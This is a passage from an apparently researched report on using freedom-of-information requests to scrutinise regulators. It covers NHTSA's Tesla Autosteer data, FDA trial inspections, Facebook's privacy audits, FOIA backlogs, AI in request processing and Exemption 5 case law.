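Only the 5,714 cars in the first row, 13% of the total, have complete data. Their deployment rate rose from 0.76 per million miles before Autosteer to 1.21 after, an increase of 59%.

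### What the new figures prove

The reanalysis shows that NHTSA's data did not support its claim. The reported drop came largely from how the agency handled missing mileage, and it would have looked bigger if Tesla had left out more readings.

The 59% increase is probably too large to be a fluke, but it does not prove that Autosteer causes crashes. When Quality Control Systems allowed for mileage, the odds of an airbag deployment were about 2.4 times as high after Autosteer was installed, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.57 to 3.8. In the same model, however, cars driven further were less likely to have a deployment, which is odd. Crashed cars may have spent time off the road for repairs, or the data may be unreliable. Quality Control Systems wrote that it could not judge whether the data were trustworthy.

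The data also don't show whether Autosteer was on when an airbag deployed. The study leaves out cars wrecked before they could receive Autosteer, which would make the "before" crash rate look too low. NHTSA had no comparison group either, because it asked Tesla only about cars that had Autopilot. Data on the same models without Autopilot would have shown how crash rates changed over those years for other reasons.

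Even a real 40% drop might have had another cause. The Drive noted that Tesla's automatic emergency braking and collision warnings could explain it, since insurance researchers had found that such features cut frontal collisions by about that much. Some of the "before" miles were driven when the cars lacked these features. Insurance records available by then suggested that Autopilot had a modest benefit at most. Owners who had enabled it made 13% fewer collision claims, but claims for injuries or for damage to other people's property did not change significantly.

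NHTSA said only that it was reviewing the report and would comment "as appropriate". Tesla gave a fuller reply to the car website Jalopnik, which published *Feds' Tesla Autosteer Safety Investigation Was Bullshit*. Tesla objected that the analysis "dismissed" all but 5,714 cars and covered only about 0.5% of the miles that Teslas had driven by 2019. Whitfield answered that he had accounted for every car and had posted the whole dataset online. Tesla's point about mileage is fair if the question is how safe its cars were in 2019, but NHTSA had based its claim on these same early miles.

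Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, told Claims Journal that the episode was "not scandalous" and that an overworked agency had made a rough calculation that people took too seriously. That plausibly explains the original mistake, but not why NHTSA then spent 21 months withholding the numbers from someone who wanted to check them.

### Safety claims since then

Tesla began publishing its own crash rates in 2018. For the last quarter of that year, it reported one crash per 2.9 million miles with Autopilot on and one per 1.6 million miles without it. The comparison is skewed in Autopilot's favour because Tesla designed Autosteer, Autopilot's steering feature, for highways, which generally have fewer crashes per mile than city streets.

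More recent claims concern Full Self-Driving, a more capable Tesla system that still requires a driver's supervision. Electrek's *Tesla's own AI trainers don't trust 'Full Self-Driving' or its safety stats* summarises a May 2026 Reuters investigation, which found that Tesla's figures overstated the system's safety about threefold. Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal set out the flaws in a letter to NHTSA the following month (U.S. Senate, 2026). Tesla counted its own crashes only if an airbag deployed, but compared them with national figures for crashes after which a vehicle was towed, many of which are milder. It also compared its fairly new cars with the average American car, which is much older.

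The senators also pointed out that NHTSA makes companies report crashes involving automated driving but doesn't ask how many miles their vehicles cover. NHTSA had mileage data in 2017, though it was flawed. Without any in the crash reports, a requester today could not use them to repeat Whitfield's exercise, even if the agency released them all. The crash details may be unavailable too, since a federal judge allowed NHTSA to withhold some of them from the Washington Post in April 2026, according to Mealey's' *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (2026).

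Other companies' claims are also disputed. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, says its cars have had 90% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers over 127 million miles. But David Zipper, a transport researcher at MIT, says nobody yet knows whether a robotaxi trip is more or less likely to end in a crash than an equivalent trip with a human driver (Fortune, 2026).

### Why ask for the data as well as the emails

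Whitfield could have requested NHTSA's emails about the 40% claim. They might have shown who wanted the claim in the report, but they probably wouldn't have exposed the error, because staff wouldn't have discussed a mistake they hadn't noticed. Raw data can reveal problems that nobody in the agency knew about.

Data also let an outsider ask questions that the agency never asked. NHTSA had pooled all the cars, but Whitfield found the pattern by sorting them by how much Tesla had reported about each one. An email usually gives only a conclusion, which the reader has to take on trust.

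A working spreadsheet is even more useful than a clean table because it preserves the agency's steps. NHTSA's file contained a second summary of the same study, which listed 84 deployments before Autosteer and 189 after. Elsewhere the file listed 86 and 192, with no explanation for the difference. Someone who received only the final rates would not have seen this discrepancy.

Requesting data also has a legal advantage, because Exemption 5 protects advice and opinion much more readily than plain facts. An agency therefore has a weaker case for withholding odometer readings than a memo about what they mean. If a company supplied the readings, though, the agency can try to withhold them under Exemption 4, as NHTSA did.

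Correspondence is still useful. Whitfield learned from a letter, in which NHTSA told Tesla it was lifting confidentiality, that the company had supplied two odometer readings per car. Without that letter, he might have misread the columns. The spreadsheet also can't show whether anyone at NHTSA doubted the 40% figure before publishing it, so it makes sense to request the data, the field descriptions and the messages about the announcement together.

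### Clinical trials that failed inspection

A dataset is much less useful if the agency redacts the one field that links it to outside sources. Charles Seife, a journalism professor at New York University, ran into this problem when he and his students compared FDA inspection records with medical journals.

The FDA inspects several hundred clinical trial sites a year to see whether researchers followed the rules and recorded their results honestly. In fiscal 2013, about 2% of 644 inspections received the worst grade, "official action indicated". The agency typically leaves out a failed site's data when it judges a drug. *Research Misconduct Identified by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Seife, 2015) examined whether doctors who read the published results hear about such failures.

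FOIA supplied only a small part of Seife's evidence, 35 documents on 20 inspections. Most of the rest were warning letters and disciplinary notices already on the FDA's website. Together, the documents covered 421 failed inspections and about 600 trials, but the FDA had usually blacked out the name of the drug or the study. Seife and his students could identify only 101 trials, some of them by matching details in the documents against trial databases, as he explained in Slate (2015).

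They linked specific violations to 57 published trials. In 22 of these, the FDA had cited researchers for falsifying or submitting false information. Only three of the 78 journal articles from the 57 trials mentioned the problems that inspectors had found. For 59 of the articles, the inspection ended at least six months before publication, so their authors usually had time to mention the problems.

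One of the trials, RECORD 4, tested the blood thinner rivaroxaban. The FDA examined 16 of its sites, found that eight failed, and declared the whole study unreliable, but the article reporting the trial's results doesn't mention any of this. In March 2009, the FDA told a committee of its advisers reviewing the drug about "significant issues" at two RECORD 4 sites. An FDA memo written three days earlier described falsified data at a site in a related trial, but Seife reports that the committee did not hear about it.

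A second blood thinner, apixaban, is a closer parallel to the Tesla case because the FDA had approved a specific claim. According to the drug's label, patients taking it were less likely to die than those taking an older drug, warfarin. Staff at one Chinese trial site had apparently altered patient records, and without that site's data the difference in deaths was no longer statistically significant. In Slate, Seife wrote that the FDA knew the claim was based on fraud. But he reported in his journal article that the difference becomes significant again if all 24 Chinese sites under suspicion are excluded, which weakens this charge. The FDA told him its reviewers had concluded that the Chinese data contained meaningful clinical information. The label may therefore have been right about the benefit, although doctors reading it could not have known about the dispute.

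The figure of three in 78 covers only the trials Seife managed to identify, so it can't be generalized to all clinical trials. How much the FDA redacted also varied with the official and the year. Some authors may have dropped the bad data before publishing without saying so, and some violations were too minor to need a correction. The FDA justified the redactions on the grounds that a trial's identity is confidential commercial information. That policy hid the misconduct and prevented anyone from measuring how common it was.

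*Tainted Research Repeatedly Re-Used to Assess Drug Effectiveness* (Emery, 2019) reports that 22 later meta-analyses, which pool the results of several studies, included at least one of the affected apixaban papers. The manufacturers, Pfizer and Bristol-Myers Squibb, replied that the falsification was confined to one site and didn't change the trial's conclusion. Four years after his study, Seife knew of no journal that had retracted the papers or warned its readers, according to The Rheumatologist.

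Another journalist, Charles Piller, later relied on FOIA much more heavily. For an investigation in the journal Science, he examined about 1,600 documents from the 11 years to 2019, nearly all of them available through FOIA requests. According to the German drug bulletin Der Arzneimittelbrief, he concluded that the FDA's supervision of trials was often careless, slow and opaque.

### The Facebook privacy assessments

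In 2011, Facebook agreed to settle Federal Trade Commission (FTC) charges that it had deceived users about their privacy. The settlement required an outside assessor to check the company's privacy programme every two years for 20 years. These checks were the FTC's main public assurance that someone was monitoring Facebook. The assessor's reports went to the agency, and the public could not easily see how thorough the checks were.

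The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group whose complaints had helped bring about the settlement, had already obtained the 2013 assessment through FOIA. In March 2018, it requested the 2015 and 2017 assessments (EPIC, 2018). News had just broken that an app developer had collected data on tens of millions of Facebook users, later put at 87 million, and passed it to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy.

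The accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) had carried out all three assessments. Each time, it found that Facebook's privacy controls were "operating with sufficient effectiveness" to give reasonable assurance that users' information was protected, according to EPIC's page on the case. The dates make this finding hard to defend:

| Assessment | What happened during the period it covered |
|---|---|
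| 2013 to 2015 | The app collected users' and their friends' data |
| 2015 to 2017 | Facebook learned that the developer had sold the data |

According to Engadget's *FTC-mandated audit cleared Facebook's privacy policies in 2017* (2018), Facebook learned of the sale in late 2015, during the second of these periods (12 February 2015 to 11 February 2017). Both assessments stated that Facebook had ways to ensure users consented before outside developers received their private information. The later one also left out a major change from 2015, when Facebook cut off the kind of access to friends' data that the app had used.

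PwC may have missed the leak rather than hidden it. The firm relied partly on interviews with Facebook employees and observation of the company's controls, so it could have missed anything that nobody told it about. The section on PwC's tests and their results might have settled the question, but the FTC blacked out much of it. Alan Butler, a lawyer at EPIC, asked in Insurance Journal (2019) whether the redacted passages contained an explanation or the audits themselves were at fault. Outsiders had the firm's conclusion but not the evidence for it, much like Whitfield before he sued NHTSA.

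The correspondence revealed more about the FTC. After the 2015 assessment, the agency complained to Facebook that PwC had not shown how Facebook dealt with the privacy effects of its acquisitions. It raised similar concerns in 2017. Both times, according to EPIC, the FTC accepted written assurances from Facebook and PwC without asking further questions.

EPIC argues that proper assessments would have alerted the FTC long before 2018. That seems likely for the 2017 report, since Facebook had known of the sale for more than a year by then, but is less certain for the 2015 report.

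EPIC's lawsuit was only partly responsible for the disclosure. EPIC acknowledges in its *Plaintiff's Motion for Partial Summary Judgement on Attorney's Fees and Costs* that the FTC was already reviewing the assessments for release because several people had asked for them. Engadget quoted from the 2017 assessment on 20 April 2018, the day EPIC sued. The records also can't have prompted the new FTC investigation that led to Facebook's $5 billion settlement in 2019, because the FTC announced that investigation in March 2018, before the records came out.

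## Why answers take months or years

By law, an agency has 20 working days to decide on a request. Whitfield waited 641 days for a spreadsheet that NHTSA already had, and the researchers who studied fast-acting fentanyl waited years for their files. Agencies often miss the deadline when a request concerns their own conduct, in part because such requests are slow to process and the queue is getting longer.

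### The clock and the tracks

The clock starts when the request reaches the right office, but no later than ten days after any of the agency's FOIA offices first receives it. The agency may pause the clock once to ask the requester for information, and whenever it needs to settle a question about fees. It may take ten extra working days in "unusual circumstances," which include a very large volume of records, a search of field offices or other separate sites, and consultation with another agency. If the agency needs even longer, it must let the requester narrow the request or agree on a later date.

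An agency that misses the deadline generally can't charge for its search, but the request stays in the queue unless the requester sues. Agencies must give an estimated completion date to anyone who asks, but many departments struggle to do so, according to *The Freedom of Information Act Ombudsman 2026 Report for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) from the Office of Government Information Services (OGIS), the federal mediation office.

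Agencies can sort requests into tracks so that small ones don't wait behind large ones. A simple request might ask for one inspection report. The Department of Justice describes a complex request as one that involves a lot of material or extra steps, such as searches in several places.

A request about how a regulator handled a danger usually belongs in the complex track. To release the emails between NHTSA and Tesla, for instance, the agency would have to search several officials' accounts and check the results for internal advice. If the emails contained Tesla's confidential information, a 1987 executive order would generally require NHTSA to notify the company and give it time to object, while the agency's deadline for responding kept running. Consulting other agencies adds to the wait. At the end of fiscal 2025, 4,124 consultations were still pending, about half the number agencies had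 received that year.

A requester can ask an agency to handle a request ahead of others by showing a "compelling need". This is either an imminent threat to someone's life or safety or, for journalists and others whose main work is informing the public, an urgent need to tell people about government activity. A danger that a regulator ignored five years ago will rarely qualify, though a current outbreak might. The agency has ten calendar days to decide whether to expedite the request. In fiscal 2025, agencies government-wide met that limit for 91% of these decisions, yet the average decision took 25 days, so a small minority of requesters must have waited far longer to learn whether their requests would be expedited.

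### How a backlog grows

The backlog consists of requests that agencies have not answered by the statutory deadline. It has more than tripled since fiscal 2015, and the Department of Justice gives these figures for the last two years:

| | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Requests received | 1,501,432 | 1,707,197 |
| Requests processed | 1,499,265 | 1,635,055 |
| Shortfall | 2,167 | 72,142 |
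| Backlog at year end | 267,056 | 339,671 |
| Growth in backlog | 66,213 | 72,615 |
| Full-time FOIA staff | 5,628 | 4,823 |
| Average wait for a simple request | 44 days | 48.96 days |

In fiscal 2025, agencies received more requests than they closed, and the backlog grew by almost exactly the difference. That match is partly a coincidence, because the backlog also grows when requests already in the queue pass their deadlines. In fiscal 2024, it grew by 66,213 for that reason, even though agencies closed nearly as many requests as they received. Agencies were probably answering new, easy requests while older ones became overdue.

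The staff who remained in fiscal 2025 closed an average of about 339 requests each, up from 266 the year before. At that pace, roughly 213 more people could have covered the shortfall, about a quarter of the 805 full-time positions that agencies lost. This estimate is rough because a request may take anywhere from an hour to a year.

The cuts also can't explain the whole problem. The backlog grew by a third in fiscal 2024, when staffing was at its highest in a decade. Annual requests have more than doubled since fiscal 2020, while staffing barely changed until the cuts.

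### What the averages hide

The Department of Homeland Security receives most of the government's requests and holds half of the backlog. Most of its requests come from immigrants or their lawyers, who want the government's file on the immigrant's case. Such a file can be long, but staff know where to find it and have redacted thousands like it. Homeland Security accounted for about 100,000 of the 136,000 extra requests that agencies closed in fiscal 2025, so the jump in output per employee is weak evidence about productivity at a food or car regulator.

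Backlogs also grew faster outside Homeland Security, rising 36% across all other agencies combined, compared with 19% at Homeland Security.

The 48.96-day average for simple requests is also misleading. Homeland Security and the Department of Justice together closed 70% of all requests, and each reported an average of 20 days or less, so the overall figure seems to be an average of the agencies' averages, in which a tiny agency counts as much as Homeland Security. It also covers only finished requests, so a request open for nine years doesn't affect the average until the agency closes it. An agency that clears its oldest cases can therefore appear to be getting slower.

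Figures for individual agencies are more useful to a requester. OGIS compared staff and backlogs across 25 of them, including these:

| Department or agency | Change in FOIA staff | Backlog, fiscal 2024 | Backlog, fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | −54% | 2,485 | 4,570 |
| Treasury | −39% | 2,791 | 2,781 |
| Agriculture (includes FSIS) | −20% | 2,270 | 3,222 |
| Health and Human Services (includes the FDA) | −18% | 12,685 | 18,360 |
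| Environmental Protection Agency | −15% | 1,564 | 1,663 |
| Office of Personnel Management | −8% | 212 | 1,652 |
| Transportation (includes NHTSA) | −7% | 8,048 | 11,250 |
| Social Security Administration | +2% | 608 | 498 |
| Small Business Administration | +51% | 413 | 113 |

Most agencies that lost FOIA staff fell further behind, but larger staff cuts did not reliably lead to larger increases in the backlog. The Treasury lost well over a third of its FOIA staff and held its backlog steady, while Transportation lost 7% and its backlog grew by 40%.

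The Education Department took an average of 171 days to complete a simple request in fiscal 2025, according to lawyer Adam Marshall in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier*.

Shaw (2026), in *Is There Anyone Who Can Respond to My FOIA Requests?*, reports that the Office of Personnel Management, which keeps data on the federal workforce, lost 12 information specialists after January 2025, seven of them through layoffs, and hired one. On paper, its FOIA staff fell only from 12 to 11. The office may have moved other employees into the work, but they would have had to learn it. Its average response time for simple requests doubled to 84 days. When Shaw tried to file a request in July 2026, he went through three apparently abandoned email inboxes and two web portals.

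### A month and a decade

Marler's law firm got a faster answer to its June 2026 request about Boar's Head. FSIS answered on 2 July, 20 working days after receiving the request. An FSIS official had telephoned the firm the day after the request arrived to clarify it. The inspection reports the firm wanted were already on the agency's website, so staff had only two offices to search.

In return for this speed, the firm also agreed by phone to drop its request for records showing whether the agency was still withholding files because of a law enforcement investigation. The agency told the firm that a related part of the request, about an appeal by the Associated Press, would cover the matter. FSIS then withheld the plant's testing information and processing procedures under Exemption 4, and internal discussions and proposed talking points under Exemption 5. The response was on time but left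 out much of what might have shown how officials handled the outbreak.

At the other extreme is a request that the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, sent to the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) in August 2006. POGO wanted a senior official's communications with companies that had won rebuilding contracts after Hurricane Katrina. One company had received its contract nine days after the official disclosed that he was seeking a job there. POGO's *For FOIA's 50th, FEMA Still Dragging Feet After 10 Years* describes the decade that followed.

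POGO narrowed its request in 2010. The next year, FEMA threatened to close it unless the group confirmed its interest within 14 days. In 2014, FEMA released 143 pages, many of them heavily redacted. Officials had found another 39 pages by December 2013, but the department's inspector general later refused to release them on privacy grounds. The inspector general also rejected POGO's appeal because it arrived four days late. When POGO asked for reconsideration in 2016, FEMA replied that it was treating this as a new request, behind 1,688 others. An employee in the inspector general's office thought the reply was probably automatic.

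The FEMA request was harder from the start because it concerned a named person's possible misconduct and passed between two offices. But those difficulties can't explain a ten-year wait, especially the time after officials had the 39 pages.

### The 2025 cuts at the health agencies

On 1 April 2025, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) began mass layoffs at the agencies it oversees. HHS cut the entire FOIA office of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and two-thirds of the FDA's records staff, leaving 50, according to CBS News' *RFK Jr. purges CDC and FDA's public records teams, despite "transparency" promises*.

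The FDA had released at least some records in response to more than 12,000 requests the year before. Current and former employees told KFF Health News that the work then largely stopped (*In Reversal, FDA Rehires Staff Tasked With Releasing Public Records*), and the agency missed several court-ordered deadlines that April. On 1 May, it recalled at least some of the people who handled records on medical devices and tobacco. An official told one of them that the job, which the department had eliminated a month earlier, was "mission critical".

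HHS moved the CDC's FOIA requests to the Office of the Secretary. The government's argument for centralising seems reasonable. CREW's *Statement of Material Facts* (2025), a court filing that quotes the government's account, describes at least seven separate FOIA offices within the FDA and eight within the National Institutes of Health. A single system could spare requesters from guessing which office holds a record. HHS planned to merge six of its nine request centres into one tracking system in 2026, but it dismissed the CDC's FOIA staff before it had that system. HHS's total backlog grew by 45% over the fiscal year.

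Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW) had sent the CDC five expedited requests on the day the office closed, and it sued. In June 2025, Judge Timothy Kelly of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia declined to order the agency to restore staff. He found that CREW had raised "serious questions" about the legality of the changes but had not shown irreparable harm, Law&Crime reported. In *CREW v. CDC* (2026), he denied both sides' motions for summary judgment, so the dispute over the closure continues.

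### Letters that close old requests

An agency can also shrink its backlog by closing requests without answering them. Under a long-standing practice, it asks people with old requests whether they are still interested, and closes the file if they don't reply. This is sensible in moderation, since some requesters have died, changed jobs or found the records elsewhere. But the agency's own delay creates the need to ask, and the longer the delay, the more likely it is that the requester's email address no longer works.

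The Department of Energy went much further on 14 August 2025, when it published a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, covering every request that its headquarters had received before 1 October 2024, except those in litigation. Requesters had 30 days to email the department, or it might close their files. The department said this would improve efficiency and cut the backlog. It also blamed a staff shortage and requests from bots, according to E&E News' *Still interested*.

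Few requesters read the Federal Register. Department of Justice guidance also recommends giving people at least 30 working days to answer a "still interested" inquiry, about two weeks more than the Energy Department allowed. Project On Government Oversight's *Energy Department's "still interested" policy violates FOIA and OIP's guidance* (2025) made that objection on behalf of several groups.

In August 2026, a federal court struck down the policy because the Act gave the Department of Energy no authority to impose it. American Oversight (2026), the watchdog group that brought the case, says the department could have closed thousands of requests under it. That number may be too high, since OGIS reports that the department's entire backlog was 1,629 requests at the end of fiscal 2024. The U.S. Agency for International Development published a similar notice in September 2025, and American Oversight's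 *Following Court Victory Against Energy Dept* (2026) reports that the group has demanded that the agency withdraw it.

In other letters, agencies tell the requester to narrow or clarify a request by a deadline. The National Security Archive's *Clarify or Close* (2026) counts 26 such letters that the group received in 2024 and 2025, 18 of which threatened to close the request. Some agencies wanted document titles, which outsiders seldom know. The Department of Energy gave the group three business days to narrow a request for military greenhouse gas reports, after a search found 92,823 pages. It was fair to ask for a narrower request, since nobody can review that many pages quickly, but three days is very little time to work out which pages matter.

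In the same letter, the Department of Energy told the National Security Archive that a request exceeding 5,000 pages "requires" narrowing, but the 5,000-page rule is about fees. An agency that misses its deadline can still charge for the search if it needs more than 5,000 pages to respond, but only after notifying the requester and making at least three good-faith attempts to discuss the scope. The Archive warns that the prospect of a bill can frighten inexperienced requesters into asking for less than they need.

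Fee disputes also pause the response deadline, though they seldom end a request. Agencies closed 0.46% of requests, or about 7,500, for fee-related reasons in fiscal 2025. That figure excludes requests that people narrowed to avoid paying.

### Too few staff or deliberate delay

A requester who has waited two years can't tell from the wait alone whether the office is understaffed or someone wants to hide the records. There is much more evidence of understaffing, most of it statistical. Agencies have more requests, fewer staff, and far more records to search. The University of Maryland College of Information's *The Case For Applying AI to FOIA Processing* predicts that large agencies will accumulate tens to hundreds of millions of archived emails. In Knight First Amendment Institute's *Tackling the Root Causes of Delays for Government Information*, Michele Kimball traces the delays to government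 infrastructure that can't handle the requests it receives.

A few organisations add heavily to agencies' workload. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, filed thousands of requests in 2024, sometimes several in a minute, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Too Many FOIA Requests, Too Little Transparency* (2026). It was entitled to file them, but each one takes staff time away from other requests.

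Evidence of obstruction comes from individual cases and is harder to interpret. POGO said FEMA's failure was so large that it "feels almost deliberate", but lost paperwork and poor coordination could have produced the same result. The Energy Department's policy was unlawful, but it applied to old requests on every subject, which suggests that officials wanted more to shrink the backlog than to hide any particular record.

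The FDA layoffs look more selective. Employees told KFF Health News that the cuts spared at least some staff who were releasing covid-19 vaccine records in lawsuits brought by Aaron Siri, who had been Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s campaign lawyer. The department fired other people who were working to court deadlines, so the court deadline for the vaccine records doesn't readily explain why those staff were spared. The account comes from anonymous employees, and it concerns who got records quickly rather than who was refused them.

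Fear may also slow the release of records. Lauren Harper of the Freedom of the Press Foundation, an advocacy group, told the Columbia Journalism Review about firings at the National Intelligence Council that followed the release of records contradicting some of President Trump's claims. Officials who saw those firings might well hesitate to release other embarrassing records. Harper also said the Act's biggest problems predate the Trump administration, though she thinks the administration has made them much worse.

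Better evidence of obstruction would be an email telling staff to hold a finished response, or a comparison showing that embarrassing requests take longer than harmless ones of similar size at the same agency. The government's annual figures don't sort requests by subject, so they can't be used for that comparison. The two explanations can also overlap. When HHS dismissed everyone in the CDC's FOIA office, delays were easy to foresee, whether or not anyone wanted to delay a particular record.

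### AI in writing and processing requests

AI has made requests easier to write. At a demonstration that Information Today described in 2024, an Atlanta journalist asked ChatGPT to write a request for bus ridership data, and it named the correct agency and cited the correct state law. This helps newcomers, and correctly addressed requests save officials time. But the same tools also make it easy to file hundreds of requests. According to Newsroom America's summary of a November 2026 MIT Technology Review report, AI tools and data start-ups are sharply increasing public records requests, straining small offices and prompting new state restrictions. The federal figures don't show how many requests were written with AI, so AI's share of the recent growth is unknown.

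Agencies are also turning to AI. In an early 2025 survey, 18.6% told OGIS that they used AI or machine learning to process requests. *Trump Admin Is Reportedly Giving FOIA Requests an AI Makeover* (Yildirim, 2026) summarises a Washington Post investigation, which found that Customs and Border Protection was acquiring a Google tool, the Interior Department used one from Microsoft, and the Department of Justice used tools from Veritone.

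In his September 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Marshall proposes sorting uses of AI in FOIA work by how likely they are to cause harm and how serious the harm would be. He considers it low-risk to use AI to acknowledge requests, answer questions about their progress and remove duplicate documents, because AI does these things well and mistakes matter little. He rates the decisions at the core of the Act as high-risk. OGIS likewise says that AI can't replace a professional's judgement about exemptions and foreseeable harm. Marshall would also require agencies to test whether each tool leads to more disclosure or faster answers. He served on an advisory subcommittee that asked the Department of Justice in 2024 for guidance on AI in FOIA work, and the department has not yet issued any.

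On 30 November, Robles (2026) reported in *HHS tests AI in FOIA processing, launches 'radical transparency' website* that HHS is already testing AI for redaction. In one trial, according to HHS's *SI FOIA Pilot Overview*, the system processed 13,089 pages in about eight hours and made 148,813 redactions. In the pages they checked by hand, staff found no missed names, personal addresses or identifying numbers. The department puts the error rate below 5%, but doesn't explain what it counts as an error or how many pages staff checked.

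A requester investigating a regulator should worry more about the opposite mistake, redacting too much. A system that blacked out every name would pass the department's check while hiding which official had received a warning. HHS says human analysts review and approve everything the system suggests, which should catch some of these mistakes. But an analyst who spent five seconds on each of those 148,813 redactions would need more than 200 hours, so either the review is very quick or the system saves much less time than the eight-hour figure implies. The overview also omits waiting times from before and after the pilot, which Marshall's test would require.

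## Withholding internal advice and debate

Regulators seldom publish their reasons for leaving a hazard alone. Officials set out those reasons in internal advice, and Exemption 5 lets agencies withhold much of it. When an agency finally answers a request, it may therefore leave out the one record that explains why it did not act.

### What Exemption 5 protects

In most lawsuits, each side must hand over relevant documents unless a legal privilege protects them. Exemption 5 lets agencies use those same privileges to withhold documents under FOIA. A judge in a lawsuit can sometimes override a privilege for someone who badly needs a document, but the Department of Justice's guide to the exemption explains that need makes no difference under FOIA. The parents of a child killed in a crash therefore have no stronger claim to a regulator's memo than anyone else.

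To qualify for Exemption 5, a record must also be internal. In 2001, the Supreme Court refused to apply the exemption to documents that the Klamath tribe, which had its own interest in a dispute over water, had shared with the Interior Department. A carmaker's email urging a regulator not to order a recall would normally fall outside the exemption too, as would the letter that the FDA sent to the maker of penicillin feed in 2004.

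Agencies most often invoke the deliberative process privilege, which requires a record to be both predecisional and deliberative. A record is predecisional if it was written before the agency reached its final decision, and deliberative if it was part of the give-and-take through which officials worked out what to do.

An agency generally can't withhold facts as internal advice, even when they appear in a memo full of advice. It must separate them out and release them unless they would inevitably reveal the deliberations. If a scientist picks five of fifty studies for a summary, for example, the agency can argue that the choice shows what she thought was important.

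Other privileges can apply to the same file. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential legal advice, such as a lawyer's opinion that the evidence is too weak to support a recall order. Work-product privilege covers what lawyers prepare for expected litigation. A separate privilege protects communications with the president and close advisers. Writing for the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court that hears many FOIA cases, Garcia (2025) applied it to agency plans, sent to the White House, for helping people register to vote. This privilege can cover a whole document, including its facts. A regulator's injury figures may therefore be easier to get from its own files than from a report it sent to the president's staff.

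The deliberative process privilege doesn't cover records created 25 years or more before the date of the request. Advice from 1977, when the FDA first proposed to withdraw its approval of antibiotics in feed, is now too old to qualify. Advice behind the 2004 letter could stay secret until 2029. The 25-year limit doesn't apply to the other privileges.

### Written refusals and silent ones

The Supreme Court's *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck & Co.* (1975) is the most useful ruling for anyone asking why an agency declined to act. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) decides disputes over unfair labour practices only if its General Counsel, a separate official, files a complaint, so the General Counsel's refusal ends the case.

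In 1971, the retailer Sears asked the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) for memos in which the General Counsel's office had explained to regional staff why they should or should not file a complaint. The Supreme Court held that Exemption 5 did not protect the memos explaining a refusal. The justices reasoned that releasing an explanation of a decision does little harm to the advice that came before it, and that the public has a strong interest in an agency's actual reasons for acting. They let the NLRB withhold the memos that told staff to file a complaint, because those contained its lawyers' strategy and the reasons would come out in the case anyway.

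A regulator's written explanation for closing a complaint looks much like the memos that Sears won access to. But the Court left open whether its rule extends to public prosecutors, and a regulator could argue that its enforcement choices are like a prosecutor's.

Staff advice behind a refusal stays protected unless the decision-maker expressly adopts it. In a companion case about a board that reviewed government contracts, Justice White let the board withhold staff reports it had used as a basis for discussion. An official who writes only "no recall" therefore keeps Exemption 5's protection for the staff memo, but loses it by writing "no recall, for the reasons in the attached memo."

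If an official never answers a memo that warns of a problem, there is no final decision to explain. The memo can still count as predecisional, because the Supreme Court said an agency need not identify a specific decision that the advice led to. A regulator that ignores a warning therefore gets more secrecy under the law than one that rejects it in writing.

### Drafts that nobody approved

The Supreme Court returned to the privilege in 2021, in *United States Fish and Wildlife Service v. Sierra Club*. The EPA was writing a rule on industrial cooling-water intakes, which can trap and kill aquatic animals. The law required it to consult two wildlife agencies. After the EPA revised the rule in November 2013, staff at those agencies drafted opinions finding that the revised rule would jeopardise protected species. Their superiors neither approved the drafts nor sent them to the EPA. The EPA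 then changed the rule again, and in 2014 the wildlife agencies issued a final opinion that the new version would not.

The Sierra Club, an environmental group, wanted the 2013 drafts, but the justices ruled against it, 7 to 2, according to the Department of Justice's *The Supreme Court's Exemption 5 Ruling in United States Fish & Wildlife*. The drafts were the last word on the 2013 version only because that version "died on the vine". A document loses protection only if it expresses a view that the agency has settled on and treats as having legal effect. It isn't enough that the document led someone to change course.

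Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting, thought that draft opinions of this kind should normally be public, because a draft finding of jeopardy leaves the EPA with almost the same few options as a final one. He would have sent the case back to determine whether these documents were such drafts or only "drafts of drafts", which he agreed an agency could withhold.

Under the majority's ruling, the privilege would not cover a functionally final decision disguised as a draft, the ABA Journal reported. The justices also sent the case back for a lower court to decide whether the agencies could release parts of the documents, according to SCOTUSblog.

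In this case the unsigned findings had an effect, since the EPA changed its rule. But the same reasoning would protect a draft in which scientists warned of a danger, if their superiors never signed it.

### The foreseeable harm standard

For requests made after 30 June 2016, an agency can withhold a predecisional and deliberative record only if it also foresees harm from releasing it, and embarrassment does not count as harm.

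The D.C. Circuit explained the standard in detail in *Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press v. Federal Bureau of Investigation* (2021). In 2007, an FBI agent had posed as an Associated Press journalist to trick a 15-year-old, who had sent bomb threats to his school, into installing tracking software. News organisations asked for records about the tactic, and the court divided the disputed ones like this:

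| Records | Privileged? | Harm shown? |
|---|---|---|
| Emails on the FBI director's letter to a newspaper defending the tactic | Yes | Yes |
| Emails between FBI staff and lawyers on changing the policy | Yes | Yes |
| Drafts of an inspector general's report | Yes | No |
| The FBI's factual corrections to that report | No | No |
| Draft slides explaining existing policy | No | No |

The FBI could withhold only the two sets of emails. To justify withholding all its deliberative material, it had offered two general paragraphs saying that release would make staff less candid. Judge Patricia Millett pointed out that the FBI had given a court nearly the same explanation in 2008, long before Congress changed the law. An agency must explain how releasing the particular kind of material at issue would damage its deliberations, not just that it could. Millett accepted that releasing the emails would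 cause harm because they showed senior officials discussing undercover tactics during a public controversy.

Her ruling on the director's letter matters for anyone requesting emails about a disputed public claim, such as NHTSA's 40% figure. Officials' messages about how to defend a policy can be privileged while the policy's future is uncertain, but messages that merely describe or defend a settled policy are not.

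After the news organisations' victory, the case went back to the district court. In June 2022, the court found the government's declarations on harm sufficient and ruled for the government, according to the Department of Justice's *The Reps. Comm. for Freedom of the Press v. FBI* (2022). An agency that loses because its explanation is vague may therefore win later with a better one.

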